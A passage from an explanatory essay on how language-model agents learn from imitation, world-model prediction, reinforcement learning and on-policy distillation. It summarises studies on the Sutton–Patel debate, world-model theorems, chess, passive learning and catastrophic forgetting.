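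Learning from graded answers could correct this overconfidence, as Gao pointed out, because an overconfident model gets less reward. But whether it does depends on how the answers are graded. Kalai and colleagues observe that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can raise a model's score under this rule but never lower it, and they argue that this is why hallucinations persist through later training.

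Kang and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they trained models with RL. A right answer scored +2 and a wrong one −3. When declining to answer also scored −3, the models guessed on unfamiliar questions. When declining scored 0, they increasingly declined, which was correct because answering then beats declining only if the answer has more than a 60% chance of being right.

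## Predicting what a person would do and predicting what will happen

A coding agent's log contains two kinds of text. Someone chose the commands, and the computer produced the output that followed. Richard Sutton's main objection to language models is that they learn what people choose to do and not what happens as a result. He made the case in 2025, when Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in *Richard Sutton*. It has four steps:

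- Training on text teaches a model to predict what a person would say or do in a given situation.
- Knowledge of the world is about experience, and above all about what will happen if one takes a certain action.
- Such knowledge has a *ground truth*, because one can predict a result, act, and see what happens. What to say next has no such check, since no continuation is right or wrong without a goal.
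- Imitating text therefore provides no world model. It doesn't provide a real *prior* either, meaning an initial belief that experience can later correct, because a prior has to be a belief about something that can be true.

### What text records

Patel replied that predicting trillions of words of internet text would require a world model, and that language models have the best world models in AI so far. Sutton answered that language models only mimic people, who do have a world model. Patel then suggested that a model predicts what comes next when it predicts the next token. Sutton considers the next token only the model's action, and predicting it is different from predicting how the world will respond.

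That is true of the tokens a model writes in use, but not of all the tokens it trains on. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, splits the probability of an action and the observation that follows it into two factors:

P(action, observation | history) = P(action | history) × P(observation | history, action)

The factor that predicts what a person would do is a policy, and the factor that predicts what will happen is a world model. If a log lists each command followed by its output, next-token prediction trains both with the same weights and objective. To predict "2 failed, 38 passed" after an edit, a model has to learn something about what the edit did.

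But text covers consequences unevenly. Singhal and colleagues noted that ordinary pretraining data contain almost no agent interactions. Most of what a model reads about results therefore comes from descriptions, such as accident reports or forum threads about a bug. Zhu cites evidence that a model trained only on Othello games forms an internal representation of the game, but warns that a model can produce plausible sequences without accurately predicting what actions do, especially when the actions are unfamiliar or the interaction is long.

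When an agent deals mainly with people, predicting what a person would do overlaps with predicting what will happen. In *Offline RL and Large Language Models*, Sergey Levine argues that a language model is most literally a model of which keys people press on a keyboard. A tutoring agent could use it to predict how a student will respond to an explanation, which for that agent is what happens next. Levine agrees with Sutton that predicting text gives a model no incentive to succeed at a task. He proposes using RL to supply the goal and the language model to predict what people will do.

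### Ground truth and surprise

Pretraining has a ground truth because it compares each of the model's predictions with the token that actually came next. If that token is part of a test result, training compares the prediction with something that really happened, though it followed someone else's action, not the model's.

Sutton also has a stricter test, which amounts to requiring a model to learn during use. Patel pointed out that a language model can predict how a user will respond if asked. Sutton replied that the model will not be surprised if the prediction is wrong, because it will not change as a result. Patel's counterexample was a model that detects midway through a mathematics problem that its approach is wrong and starts again. That is a change within the context, while Sutton wants the experience to change the weights. A model could fail this test and still predict many outcomes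 correctly.

The objection about priors is weaker once training includes a goal. Patel argued that imitation gives a model reasonable ways to approach problems, so it sometimes succeeds and RL can reinforce those successes. Sutton rejected this as a description of pretraining, but he accepts that people can supply prior knowledge in RL, where the reward defines what is right and makes the knowledge testable. Developers add such a reward when they apply RL to a language model. When Patel mentioned models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to planning with known rules, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world must be learned.

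His remaining objection is historical. He grants that starting from human knowledge and then learning from experience is not wrong in principle. In practice, he says, researchers who started this way became locked into it and lost to those whose methods made better use of computing power. He describes his psychological explanation for this as speculation.

The two also disagreed about how children learn. Sutton said that nobody shows an infant how to move its eyes or wave its hands, and that animals learn by prediction and by trial and error. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on Arctic seal hunting, which involves too many steps for one person to work out, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but considered this a small addition to more basic kinds of learning.

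### Learning to experiment from recordings

An agent might learn from recordings how to find out facts it needs that the recordings don't contain. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a game about five variables, A to E, some of which influence others in a pattern that changes every round. An expert first sets each variable in turn and watches what happens to the others. It then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chooses the best variable to change.

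The learner trained only by imitating recordings of this expert, and in every training round D had no effect on E, even indirectly. In the test rounds, the strongest influence on E ran through D. The learner ran its own experiments, discovered this new connection and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's strategy than to simpler rules, such as repeating the intervention that had produced the highest value of E.

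In a harder version with ten variables, a cue showed which five mattered in each round. The learner experimented only on those five, even for combinations it had not seen in training.

The team also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond next-word prediction. In the test game, an object earned a reward for being unique in colour, shape or texture, and the model had to find out by experiment which of the three counted. Its prompt contained four worked examples covering only two of the three. The model could still work out when the third counted, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

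These learners avoided self-delusion, the error of treating one's own action as evidence of what an expert knew, probably because the expert in the five-variable game started out as ignorant as the learner and made its discoveries where the learner could see them. In Ortega and colleagues' box game, the expert knew the answer beforehand, and the recordings left out that knowledge.

Lampinen and colleagues think internet text contains many useful examples of this kind, including scientific articles and accounts of debugging. They still expect models trained actively to have more reliable strategies than models trained passively. Their learners also had to act during the test, because they learned the facts about each new system by experimenting. So an agent can learn how to investigate through imitation, but it still has to get the findings through its own actions.

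### Correction without prediction

An agent can also learn from outcomes without predicting them. The clearest case is a plain *policy-gradient* method, a type of RL that Sutton helped invent. The agent tries an action, receives a reward, and adjusts its weights to make the action more likely in proportion to the reward.

Suppose our coding agent has two ways to repair a certain kind of bug. Repair A passes the tests 80% of the time and repair B 30% of the time. Let p be the probability that the agent chooses A. If a single adjustable number determines p in the standard way, the average change in that number after one attempt is proportional to

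p(1 − p) × (0.8 − 0.3)

This is positive whenever p is between 0 and 1, so the agent eventually chooses A almost every time. But it never estimates either success rate or learns what the test output will look like. If the success rates had been 60% and 50%, it would have learned more slowly but ended up with the same policy, so nobody could recover the rates from its final behaviour.

Many RL methods also train a predictor of future reward. In Sutton's example, a chess player has a value function that estimates its chance of winning. When the player captures a piece, the estimate rises, and the increase reinforces the capture immediately, before the game ends. GRPO, which developers often use for language models, trains no such predictor. Instead, the model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average.

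So an agent can be corrected by outcomes without predicting them. Sutton separates the two in his description of an agent, which has a policy, a value function, a perception component and a *transition model* (a world model in the sense used here). He says an agent learns its transition model from everything it observes after acting, of which reward is a small but crucial part. By that standard, training a language model on graded attempts gives it the goal he says is missing, but doesn't directly train the world model.

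A world model could help with two weaknesses of the plain learner. First, if the goal changes from passing the tests to making the program faster, the learner's preference for A may be useless, but knowledge of what each repair does to the code would still apply. Second, the learner can learn to avoid a disastrous action only by taking it during training or by generalising from a similar one.

### A theorem about general agents

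The first weakness suggests that an agent able to pursue many different goals must know a lot about its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this. The theorem applies to any agent that meets its conditions, even one trained without predicting outcomes.

Each goal in the theorem is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one situation and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's *depth* is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this agent must succeed at least 45% of the time.

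The proof recovers the world model from the agent's choices. Imagine an unreliable test that passes on 30% of runs, whatever the agent does. The agent can achieve its goal in either of two ways:

- Press button A, then see at most k passes in the next 100 runs.
- Press button B, then see more than k passes in the next 100 runs.

When k is 10, the best choice is clearly B, and when k is 50 it is clearly A. An optimal agent switches at about 30. An observer who sees only which button the agent presses can therefore work out that the test passes about 30% of the time. Repeating the procedure for every situation, action and possible result gives a complete world model. If P is the true probability of a result, the error in the estimate is at most

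√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.22 for a depth of 11, 0.07 for a depth of 101 and 0.02 for a depth of 1,001. The longer the goals an agent can handle, the more accurate its world model must be. Rare results are an exception, because an imperfect agent may know little about them.

The theorem also assumes that the environment has finitely many situations and fixed rules, that the agent sees the whole situation and never acts at random, and that every situation can be reached from every other. The last assumption rules out irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a database.

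However, Richens and colleagues proved that an agent whose goals concern only the next step can be optimal even though nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices. Like the learner with two repairs, it only has to know which action is best.

They also used a random environment with 20 situations and 5 actions to test agents that broke the main condition. All the agents failed completely at some goals. The procedure still recovered a fairly accurate world model, and the average error shrank as goal depth increased, at about the rate in the formula.

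*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The result also holds for agents that act partly at random if δ is below ½. Above that, an agent could meet the requirement by tossing a coin to choose between the two buttons. The result also holds when the agent sees only part of the situation, but because the goals refer to the true situation, an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it may not need to know the underlying world at all.

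The theorem implies that an agent without a world model can't be good at a wide range of long tasks, which supports Sutton's view of what intelligence requires. But it applies however the agent was trained, so a language model that became that capable through imitation alone would also contain a world model. The theorem doesn't settle whether imitation can produce that capability. It also doesn't show that an agent uses the model to plan, only that the agent's behaviour contains the information.

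### Moves and values in chess

A more practical way to study prediction is to keep the examples the same and change what the learner has to predict. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) does this with positions from 10 million online chess games. Stockfish, a leading chess engine, provided three kinds of label for each position: the best move, the chance of winning, and the chance of winning after each legal move.

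The team trained a small network for each kind of prediction. The behaviour cloning network, which predicted the best move, solved 65.7% of a set of chess puzzles. The network that predicted the value of positions solved 77.5%, and the one that predicted the value of moves solved 83.3%.

The third network had far more labels to learn from, because a position has only one best move but typically about 29 legal ones. When the team trained all three networks on the same amount of data, the results largely confirmed that this explained its advantage. The advantage is therefore weak evidence that an agent learns more from consequences than from actions. The comparison between the other two networks is also uneven. To choose a move, the network that valued positions had to evaluate the position after every legal move, and the rules of chess supplied those positions, which in effect gave it a perfect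 world model for one move ahead.

None of the networks learned from playing. The values were Stockfish's estimates rather than the results of games, so predicting them was another way of imitating Stockfish. The experiment does show that an expert's judgement of the moves it rejected contains a lot of information that a record of its chosen moves leaves out. A programmer's log has the same gap, since it doesn't show what the other possible edits would have done.

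The largest network, which predicted the value of moves, reached a grandmaster-level rating against people but still played worse than Stockfish. It also had trouble finishing games it was winning. When several moves all had a winning chance near 100%, nothing made it choose the quickest win, so it could switch between plans and occasionally draw. To work around this, the team had Stockfish choose the move in such positions.

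Predicting the future can help an imitator even without an expert's judgement of values. Microsoft's *Rethinking imitation learning with Predictive Inverse Dynamics Models* describes agents that predict where the demonstrator was heading, then work out which action leads there. In a 3D video game, such an agent succeeded 85% of the time after 15 demonstrations, while behaviour cloning levelled off at around 60%. Microsoft attributes the higher success rate to reduced ambiguity, because people with different aims act differently in the same situation. The method can do worse than behaviour cloning if its predictions are too unreliable.

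### Trying the actions the expert rejected

The environment can supply some of the information missing from a programmer's log. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang and colleagues record what happens when the model tries its own actions in the situations the demonstrator faced. They use these records in two ways, neither of which needs a reward.

One, which the team calls *implicit world modelling*, is the world-model training that raised a small model's success in an online store. For example, if the model enters an invalid date on a travel website, it learns to predict the error message.

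In *self-reflection*, the model is given the results of both the expert's action and one of its own, and writes an explanation of why the expert's was better. Suppose a customer wants a shirt for under $20. The expert picked a blue one for $15, and the model proposed a red one for $30. The explanation would be that the red shirt is over budget. The model then learns to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action.

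The table shows success rates for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, except for the search questions, where it shows how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones.

| Environment | Imitation alone | With world modelling | With self-reflection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (experiments) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
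| BFCLv3 (tool use) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service tools) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (search questions) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop (online store) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both methods improved every result. World modelling did particularly well in the online store, where the site responds predictably to each action. Self-reflection had its largest advantage in travel planning and science experiments, where more failures came from poor reasoning. On unfamiliar household tasks, world modelling raised the model's success rate from 63.3% to 78.1%, a much larger gain than on familiar ones.

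The records also made up for missing demonstrations. In the online store, training with either method on an eighth of the demonstrations gave better results than training by imitation alone on all of them.

The contrast between good and bad actions explains some of the improvement, and seeing their results seems to add more. When the model wrote explanations for the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to, its success in the online store fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. Another version learned to prefer the expert's action to its own without seeing either result. It reached 53.1% before its training collapsed, a gain about half as large as that from world modelling.

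Early experience also prepared models for RL. In all three environments where the team then applied GRPO, models that had first learned from their own actions performed better than those that had only imitated. Models that went straight to RL did worst and trained unstably. This supports Patel's claim that imitation is a useful starting point, at least with these methods and models of this size.

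### Does the prediction have to be correct?

Learning to predict results might improve an agent by teaching it how its environment works, or in other ways, such as by giving it practice at reasoning before acting. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, separated these explanations by training models on false predictions.

The experiment started from a method that asks a model to predict the next observation and uses RL to reward predictions similar to the real one. One version replaced the correct observation with a real observation from a different moment. Another used a coin toss to determine the reward. The table gives results for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters in ALFWorld, with a list of permitted actions in the prompt.

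| Training reward | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| Match with the true observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Match with a wrong observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin toss | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on wrong observations made the predictions much worse but kept about nine tenths of the gain in single attempts. Even the coin toss kept almost three quarters. When the prompt didn't list the permitted actions, the model trained on true observations succeeded in 9.0% of single attempts, compared with 14.5% and 14.3% for the other two.

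All the trained models more often considered several actions and revised their first choice, and they spent less time in loops. With the list, the untrained model had spent about a quarter of its steps repeating itself and had failed to carry out any action in 63% of them. Such a model can improve a lot from training even if the training teaches it nothing about the environment. Correct observations still helped when the list was available and the model had only one attempt, so they seem to have made it better at choosing among the listed actions.

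This is a serious problem for studies that compare a model only before and after world-model training. It is less of a problem for early experience, which was compared with a model that had already learned from demonstrations how to act in the environment. A version of early experience with mismatched observations would be a stronger test.

*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes another comparison that is hard to explain by general training effects. In ordinary RL, an agent learns from graded attempts but isn't trained to predict the environment's responses. The paper's method, PaW, adds this prediction task and leaves the RL part of the training objective unchanged.

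This raised the ALFWorld success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO from 70.0% to 77.9%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 77.6% to 80.6% with GRPO, but only from 90.8% to 91.8% with a stronger RL method. The gains in the online store ranged from 2.9 to 9.1 points. Predicting responses helped most where RL alone had left a lot of room for improvement.

PaW trains more heavily on some parts of an observation than others, because much of a web page is impossible to predict and useless to know. Under the usual training objective, a product code that the model gave a 1% probability would affect the model's weights about twice as strongly as a word it gave 50%. Lu and colleagues changed the objective so that the product code has about a twenty-fifth of the word's influence. The method also concentrates on responses to actions the model was unsure about, and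 it puts less emphasis on prediction as the agent's rewards improve.

Other recent methods go further in choosing what to predict. A coding agent would gain more from predicting which test will fail than the time stamp beside it. *Model What Matters* (2026) uses the agent's later responses to select which parts of an observation the agent should learn to predict. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026), the agent states what it understands about the environment and what it is unsure of, and its training targets come from those statements. This consistently worked better than predicting the next observation, though the tests used only Qwen models.

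In all of these methods, the agent makes its predictions in training and then acts without them. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes an alternative in which a world model predicts the result of each candidate action, a value model scores the predicted results, and the agent carries out the best one. This takes more computation at every step, which may not always be worthwhile. Zhu cites a robot policy that learned to predict future video frames in training and performed competitively without generating them in use. The case for predicting first is strongest when the agent can't undo an action after seeing its result.

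## Own attempts, graded results, or both

RL differs from imitation in two ways. The model learns from its own attempts instead of someone else's, and it receives grades for the results. When RL works better, either change could be the reason. Some training methods make only one of the changes, which helps separate their effects.

| | Without grades | With grades |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone else's attempts | SFT on demonstrations | Filtered imitation, offline RL |
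| The learner's own attempts | An expert's corrections, as in DAgger and on-policy distillation | Online RL |

Like filtered imitation, *offline RL* uses a fixed set of graded recordings, but it can also learn from the failures, for example by estimating how well each action works. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model rates each token. In *online RL*, the ordinary kind, the model keeps making new attempts during training.

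### Two gradients

A gradient gives the direction in which training changes a model's weights. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compare the training objectives of SFT and RL. For a task x and an attempt y, the corresponding gradients are:

- Imitation: the average of ∇ log π(y | x), over attempts y by the demonstrator
- RL: the average of A(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x), over attempts y by the model itself

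The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in the weights that makes attempt y more likely. The *advantage* A compares the attempt's reward with the rewards of other attempts at the same task, as in GRPO. A negative advantage makes the attempt less likely.

The formulas differ only in who makes the attempts and in the factor A. Filtered imitation uses the demonstrator's attempts but gives each one a weight of 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed.

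A model learns nothing, on average, from practice without feedback. If every attempt had a weight of 1, the changes to the model would average out to exactly zero, because the probabilities of all possible attempts must add up to 1. A model's own attempts are useful only if a test, a teacher or some other source provides information about them.

Training a model on its own ungraded attempts can harm it. In an experiment described in the 2025 report *On-Policy Distillation*, the AI company Thinking Machines fine-tuned a Qwen3 model on answers that the same model had written, and it got worse at following instructions. A likely reason is that each batch of answers differs by chance from the model's average behaviour, so the first updates change the model slightly. From then on, the stored answers come from what is effectively a different model.

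### One bug, two repairs

Suppose demonstrators choose repair A for a certain bug 60% of the time and repair B 40% of the time. A works in 90% of cases and B in 30%.

An agent that imitates all the demonstrations succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66%. If it imitates only the successes, it chooses A more often, because A accounts for 0.54 / 0.66 = 82% of them, and its success rate rises to 79%. An optimal RL policy always chooses A and succeeds 90% of the time.

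| Training | Chooses A | Succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation of all demonstrations | 60% | 66% |
| Imitation of successes | 82% | 79% |
| The same, after a second round on the agent's own successes | 93% | 86% |
| After a third round | 98% | 89% |
| RL at its optimum | 100% | 90% |

One round of filtering stops at 79% because some of the successes used B, and the filter keeps lucky choices along with good ones. If the agent then makes its own attempts and imitates its successes, each round triples the odds of choosing A. Repeatedly filtering one's own attempts is a simple form of RL.

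Grading alone is enough in this example. An offline learner could count how often each repair worked in the log and always choose A, without making any attempts itself. An expert who corrected the agent's own attempts without grades would still recommend A only 60% of the time, so the agent would stay at 66%. Grading is enough here because there is only one decision and the log contains many examples of both repairs. In a long task, the log will lack most of what an agent might do.

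### The same experience for a passive learner

In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein linked the movements of two kittens so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where they went. Only that kitten developed adequate vision.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar experiment with Atari games. An active agent played, and a passive agent with the same kind of network trained on the active agent's experience. Both received the same data, including the rewards, in the same order, but they started from different random weights.

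The passive agent generally did far worse. The team call this the *tandem effect*, after the bicycle on which both riders follow the same route but only the front rider steers. They found it across 57 games and with several other types of agent and task.

These agents estimate the value of each possible action and choose the action with the highest estimate. The two networks' estimates tended to agree for the actions the active agent usually took, but less for the others. After 100 million steps, the networks gave the highest estimate to different actions in more than 75% of situations on average.

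The active agent rarely tries actions it rates as bad, so its data contain little about them. If the passive agent overestimates one of these actions, it will choose that action when it plays, and nothing in its training data will correct the mistake. An active agent with the same wrong estimate would try the action, get a low score and lower its estimate.

The team tested other explanations. Agents of this kind learn partly from their own predictions of future reward, which can amplify errors. Training the passive agent on the active agent's predictions instead of its own closed only a small part of the gap. More training on the same data made the passive agent worse. It did better when the active agent acted at random more often, so the data covered more actions.

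In another version, the team copied a trained agent, including its weights. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on the data from that play. The copy started out as good as the original, but its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. Passive training could therefore destroy a skill the network already had.

When 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own experience, the gap shrank substantially, and when half did, it disappeared.

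This is strong evidence that graded data from someone else can be a poor substitute for one's own, but it applies most directly to agents that choose the action with the highest estimated value. Such agents tend to pick the actions they overestimate. A passive network that learned to copy the active network's value estimates did much better, and in some games it did as well as the active network. A coding agent that learned values from a strong agent's log could still overestimate an edit that the strong agent never makes, and it would have to try the edit to find out.

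### A teacher instead of a test

On-policy distillation allows the opposite comparison, because the student makes its own attempts but nobody grades their results. For each token the student writes, it receives the reward

log π_teacher(token | text so far) − log π_student(token | text so far)

If the student gave the token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the reward is ln 0.1, or about −2.3. On average, the student gets the highest reward when its probabilities match the teacher's. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that the update has the form of a policy gradient, with the teacher's probabilities in place of the usual reward. So the method uses the mathematics of RL without any information about whether the attempt worked.

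In an example from Thinking Machines, a student model is asked how many ice cubes will be left in a frying pan. The right answer is none, because they melt, but the student treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher gave low ratings to the phrases that led the student to the wrong answer, but not to the answer itself, which was predictable from the text before it. A test of the answer would have marked it wrong without showing where the reasoning had failed.

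Detailed feedback of this kind makes learning much cheaper. Thinking Machines cites the following results from the developers of Qwen3, on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition:

| Training | Score | Computing time (GPU hours) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation of a teacher's answers | 55.0% | Not reported |
| The same, then RL | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

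In its own experiment, Thinking Machines started with a student model that scored 60% after training on 400,000 answers from a teacher model. On-policy distillation on about 77,000 more problems raised the score to 70%. The company estimates that ordinary imitation would have needed about 2 million problems and at least nine times as much computation to reach 70%, assuming the early trend had continued.

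In RL, the student gets only one score per attempt, however long the answer is, whereas a teacher model scores every token. To measure the difference, the company trained a model with RL, then used it to teach a copy of the model from before that training. The copy reached the teacher's level in 7 to 10 times fewer updates and with 50 to 100 times less computation.

However, that teacher's ability came from RL. Thinking Machines suggests that RL spends most of its computation searching for good strategies, and that distillation is a shortcut to learning them once they have been found. I think this is how to read the compute comparisons, which leave out the compute used to produce the teacher. They show that a student can do without graded results if its teacher has already learned from them.

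On-policy distillation has since become common. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose developers have used it. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) applies it to mid-training, where the student continues passages from the training text and a teacher rates the continuations.

Recent work has also found limits to on-policy distillation. A weak student may write text so poor that practising on it teaches little. *Interpolated Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore generates the practice text from a mixture of the student and the teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the two models need compatible ways of thinking, and that a teacher with higher scores may still fail if it has nothing new to offer. On-policy distillation also does little to teach a student things that the teacher does but the student never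 tries.

As in the RL training of *K2-Horizon*, the student in *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reads the environment's responses but never trains to predict them.

### Memorizing and generalizing

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared SFT and RL on two tasks whose rules they could change. Their widely cited paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, found that RL teaches a model rules it can apply in new situations, while SFT teaches it to repeat its training examples.

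The first was a card game in which a model had to combine four numbers to make 24. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. The second was finding a route through a city. The model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right" instead.

The researchers started from an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that had already had some SFT, then continued training it with either SFT or RL. The table shows the percentage of card games solved and of navigation steps that were correct under the unfamiliar rules.

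| Task | Before | After SFT | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown in images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation with text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

In navigation, SFT almost completely destroyed an ability the model already had. The gains from RL were modest compared with that loss, and RL still needed the initial SFT to get the model to answer in a usable format.

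The experiment doesn't show which feature of RL made the difference. The RL model practised on its own attempts, received grades, and could revise an answer several times after reading a verifier's comments. Chu and colleagues found that allowing more rounds of revision improved generalization.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that the training prompts cause much of SFT's failure to generalize. If the jack always counts as 10 in training, the model can ignore the sentence that gives its value. To check this, they gave models a new rule but scored their answers by the old one. The models mostly did about as well as they had in training, so they had learned the game but were ignoring the rule in the prompt.

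The remedy was to vary the rules during training. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, each example used random words for the four directions and defined them. The models then did much better with unfamiliar commands.

This shows that SFT can generalize to new instructions without graded results. It doesn't fully explain the original comparison, because RL training also used a single rule and did not do the same damage. This may be partly because RL changes a model less. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, keeping the SFT model close to its original version also helped, though less than varying the prompts.

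Lin and colleagues found that training on varied prompts taught models to follow new instructions, but that models needed demonstrations with written reasoning to solve harder puzzles. With both varied prompts and written reasoning, SFT matched or exceeded RL. The reasoning came from a model they had trained with RL on each task, and they kept only its correct solutions. The student model therefore learned by imitation, but grading had shaped its examples, both through the RL training and through the removal of incorrect solutions.

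The amount of data also matters. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on twelve sets of tasks from other fields. RL raised its average score there from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem did just as well in mathematics but worse in the other fields.

However, RL had generated eight solutions to each problem. When the team gave SFT as many correct solutions as RL had generated, about 39,000, it came close to RL in the other fields. When the team also added about 98,000 wrong solutions to match RL's total, SFT did about as well as RL. The best mixture did better than RL, and 90% of its solutions came from a model trained with RL.

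Hou and colleagues suggest that copying wrong solutions helped because many of them contain correct intermediate steps. They also found that larger datasets included more of the rarer solution methods, which were useful in other fields. So more varied examples can sometimes help even when they include failures.

Some of the original gap may have come from how the models formatted their answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the RL model scored 45.7%, while the model trained on one solution per problem from a larger Qwen model scored 1.1%. The second score is far below what guessing would get, which suggests that this model often failed to give its answer in the expected form.

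SFT on narrow demonstrations does more damage than narrow RL, but good demonstrations can close the gap. Together, these results don't support the slogan that SFT memorizes and RL generalizes. In both of the studies that criticize this slogan, though, much of the best data came from models that had learned from graded attempts.

### Forgetting old skills

Training on a new task can make a model worse at things it could already do, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot model to pick up a can. They did many SFT and RL runs for each task so that they could compare models that had learned it equally well.

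RL left the old skills nearly unchanged. SFT improved the new skill at the expense of the old ones, especially in mathematics.

The team found that they could predict forgetting from how much training had changed the model's answers on the *new* task. They measured the change by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. For a new policy q and an original policy p, it is

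KL(q, p) = sum of q(y) × ln(q(y) / p(y)) over all answers y

Suppose a coding agent chooses repair X 45% of the time, repair Y 5% of the time, and a repair that fails the other 50%. X and Y always work. If the agent learns from its own successes, it will choose X 90% of the time and Y 10%, and the divergence from its original policy is ln 2, or about 0.7. If it learns from a programmer who always uses Y, the divergence is ln 20, or about 3.0. Both new policies always succeed, but matching the programmer requires a much larger change.

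Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all policies that always succeed, the one obtained by keeping one's own successes diverges least from the original policy. They also prove, in a simplified setting, that RL converges to the successful policy closest to the original. They call this preference for small changes *RL's razor*. Measuring the divergence with the two policies in the opposite order predicted forgetting best, but the order used here was almost as good.

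Next they tested whether RL forgets less because the model makes its own attempts or because it also learns from failures. They compared four methods on the science questions:

| Method | Whose answers | Learns from wrong answers | Forgetting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | The model's own | Yes | Low |
| Imitation of the model's own successes | The model's own | No | Low |
| SimPO, an offline method that compares good and bad answers | Someone else's | Yes | High |
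| SFT | Someone else's | No | High |

The results depended on whose answers the model learned from. All four methods need some way to identify good answers, so the experiment isolates the effect of learning from the model's own attempts.

Imitation can nevertheless cause even less forgetting than RL. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, a network had to answer with any even digit if the image showed an even number, and any odd digit otherwise. Researchers calculated which correct labels required the smallest change to the network. SFT on those labels preserved more of the network's old skill than RL did. Training on the answers of an RL-trained model worked as well as RL. A model's own attempts are therefore a convenient way to find a solution close to what it already does, but labels from another source can also do this.

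Staying close to the original model is a drawback when a model has to learn facts it doesn't know. RL can't reinforce a company's internal rules if the model never states them, but imitation can teach them. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its internal documents, which raised the model's score on questions about them from 18% to 43% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 45%. Mixing in ordinary chat examples gave scores of 36% and 79%. The company then used on-policy distillation, in which the original model gave feedback on the student's own answers, and the scores rose to 41% and 83%.

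### The same judgements, used twice

Developers often train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers, and they can use these choices in two ways. An *offline* method adjusts the policy directly to make the preferred answers more likely relative to the others. An *online* method first trains a *reward model* to predict which answers people would prefer. The policy then generates new answers, and the reward model grades them.

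Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, found that the extra steps help, even though the human judgements are the same in both cases. They compared the methods on preference data for summaries, chat, helpfulness and harmlessness, using a large preference model in place of human judges. The online method reached a higher peak score on all four, and it usually did better than the offline method at the same distance from the starting model.

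One possible explanation is that online training covers a wider range of answers. To test this, the team trained offline on all the answers and grades from an online run, in random order. This made little difference except on the chat data. Training on the same data in the original order reproduces the online run exactly. Performance held up when the data were shuffled a little but not when they were shuffled a lot, so the answers seem most useful when they come from a recent version of the policy.

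Better answers did not help much either. Offline training on answers from the final, strongest online policy only slightly improved the starting model.

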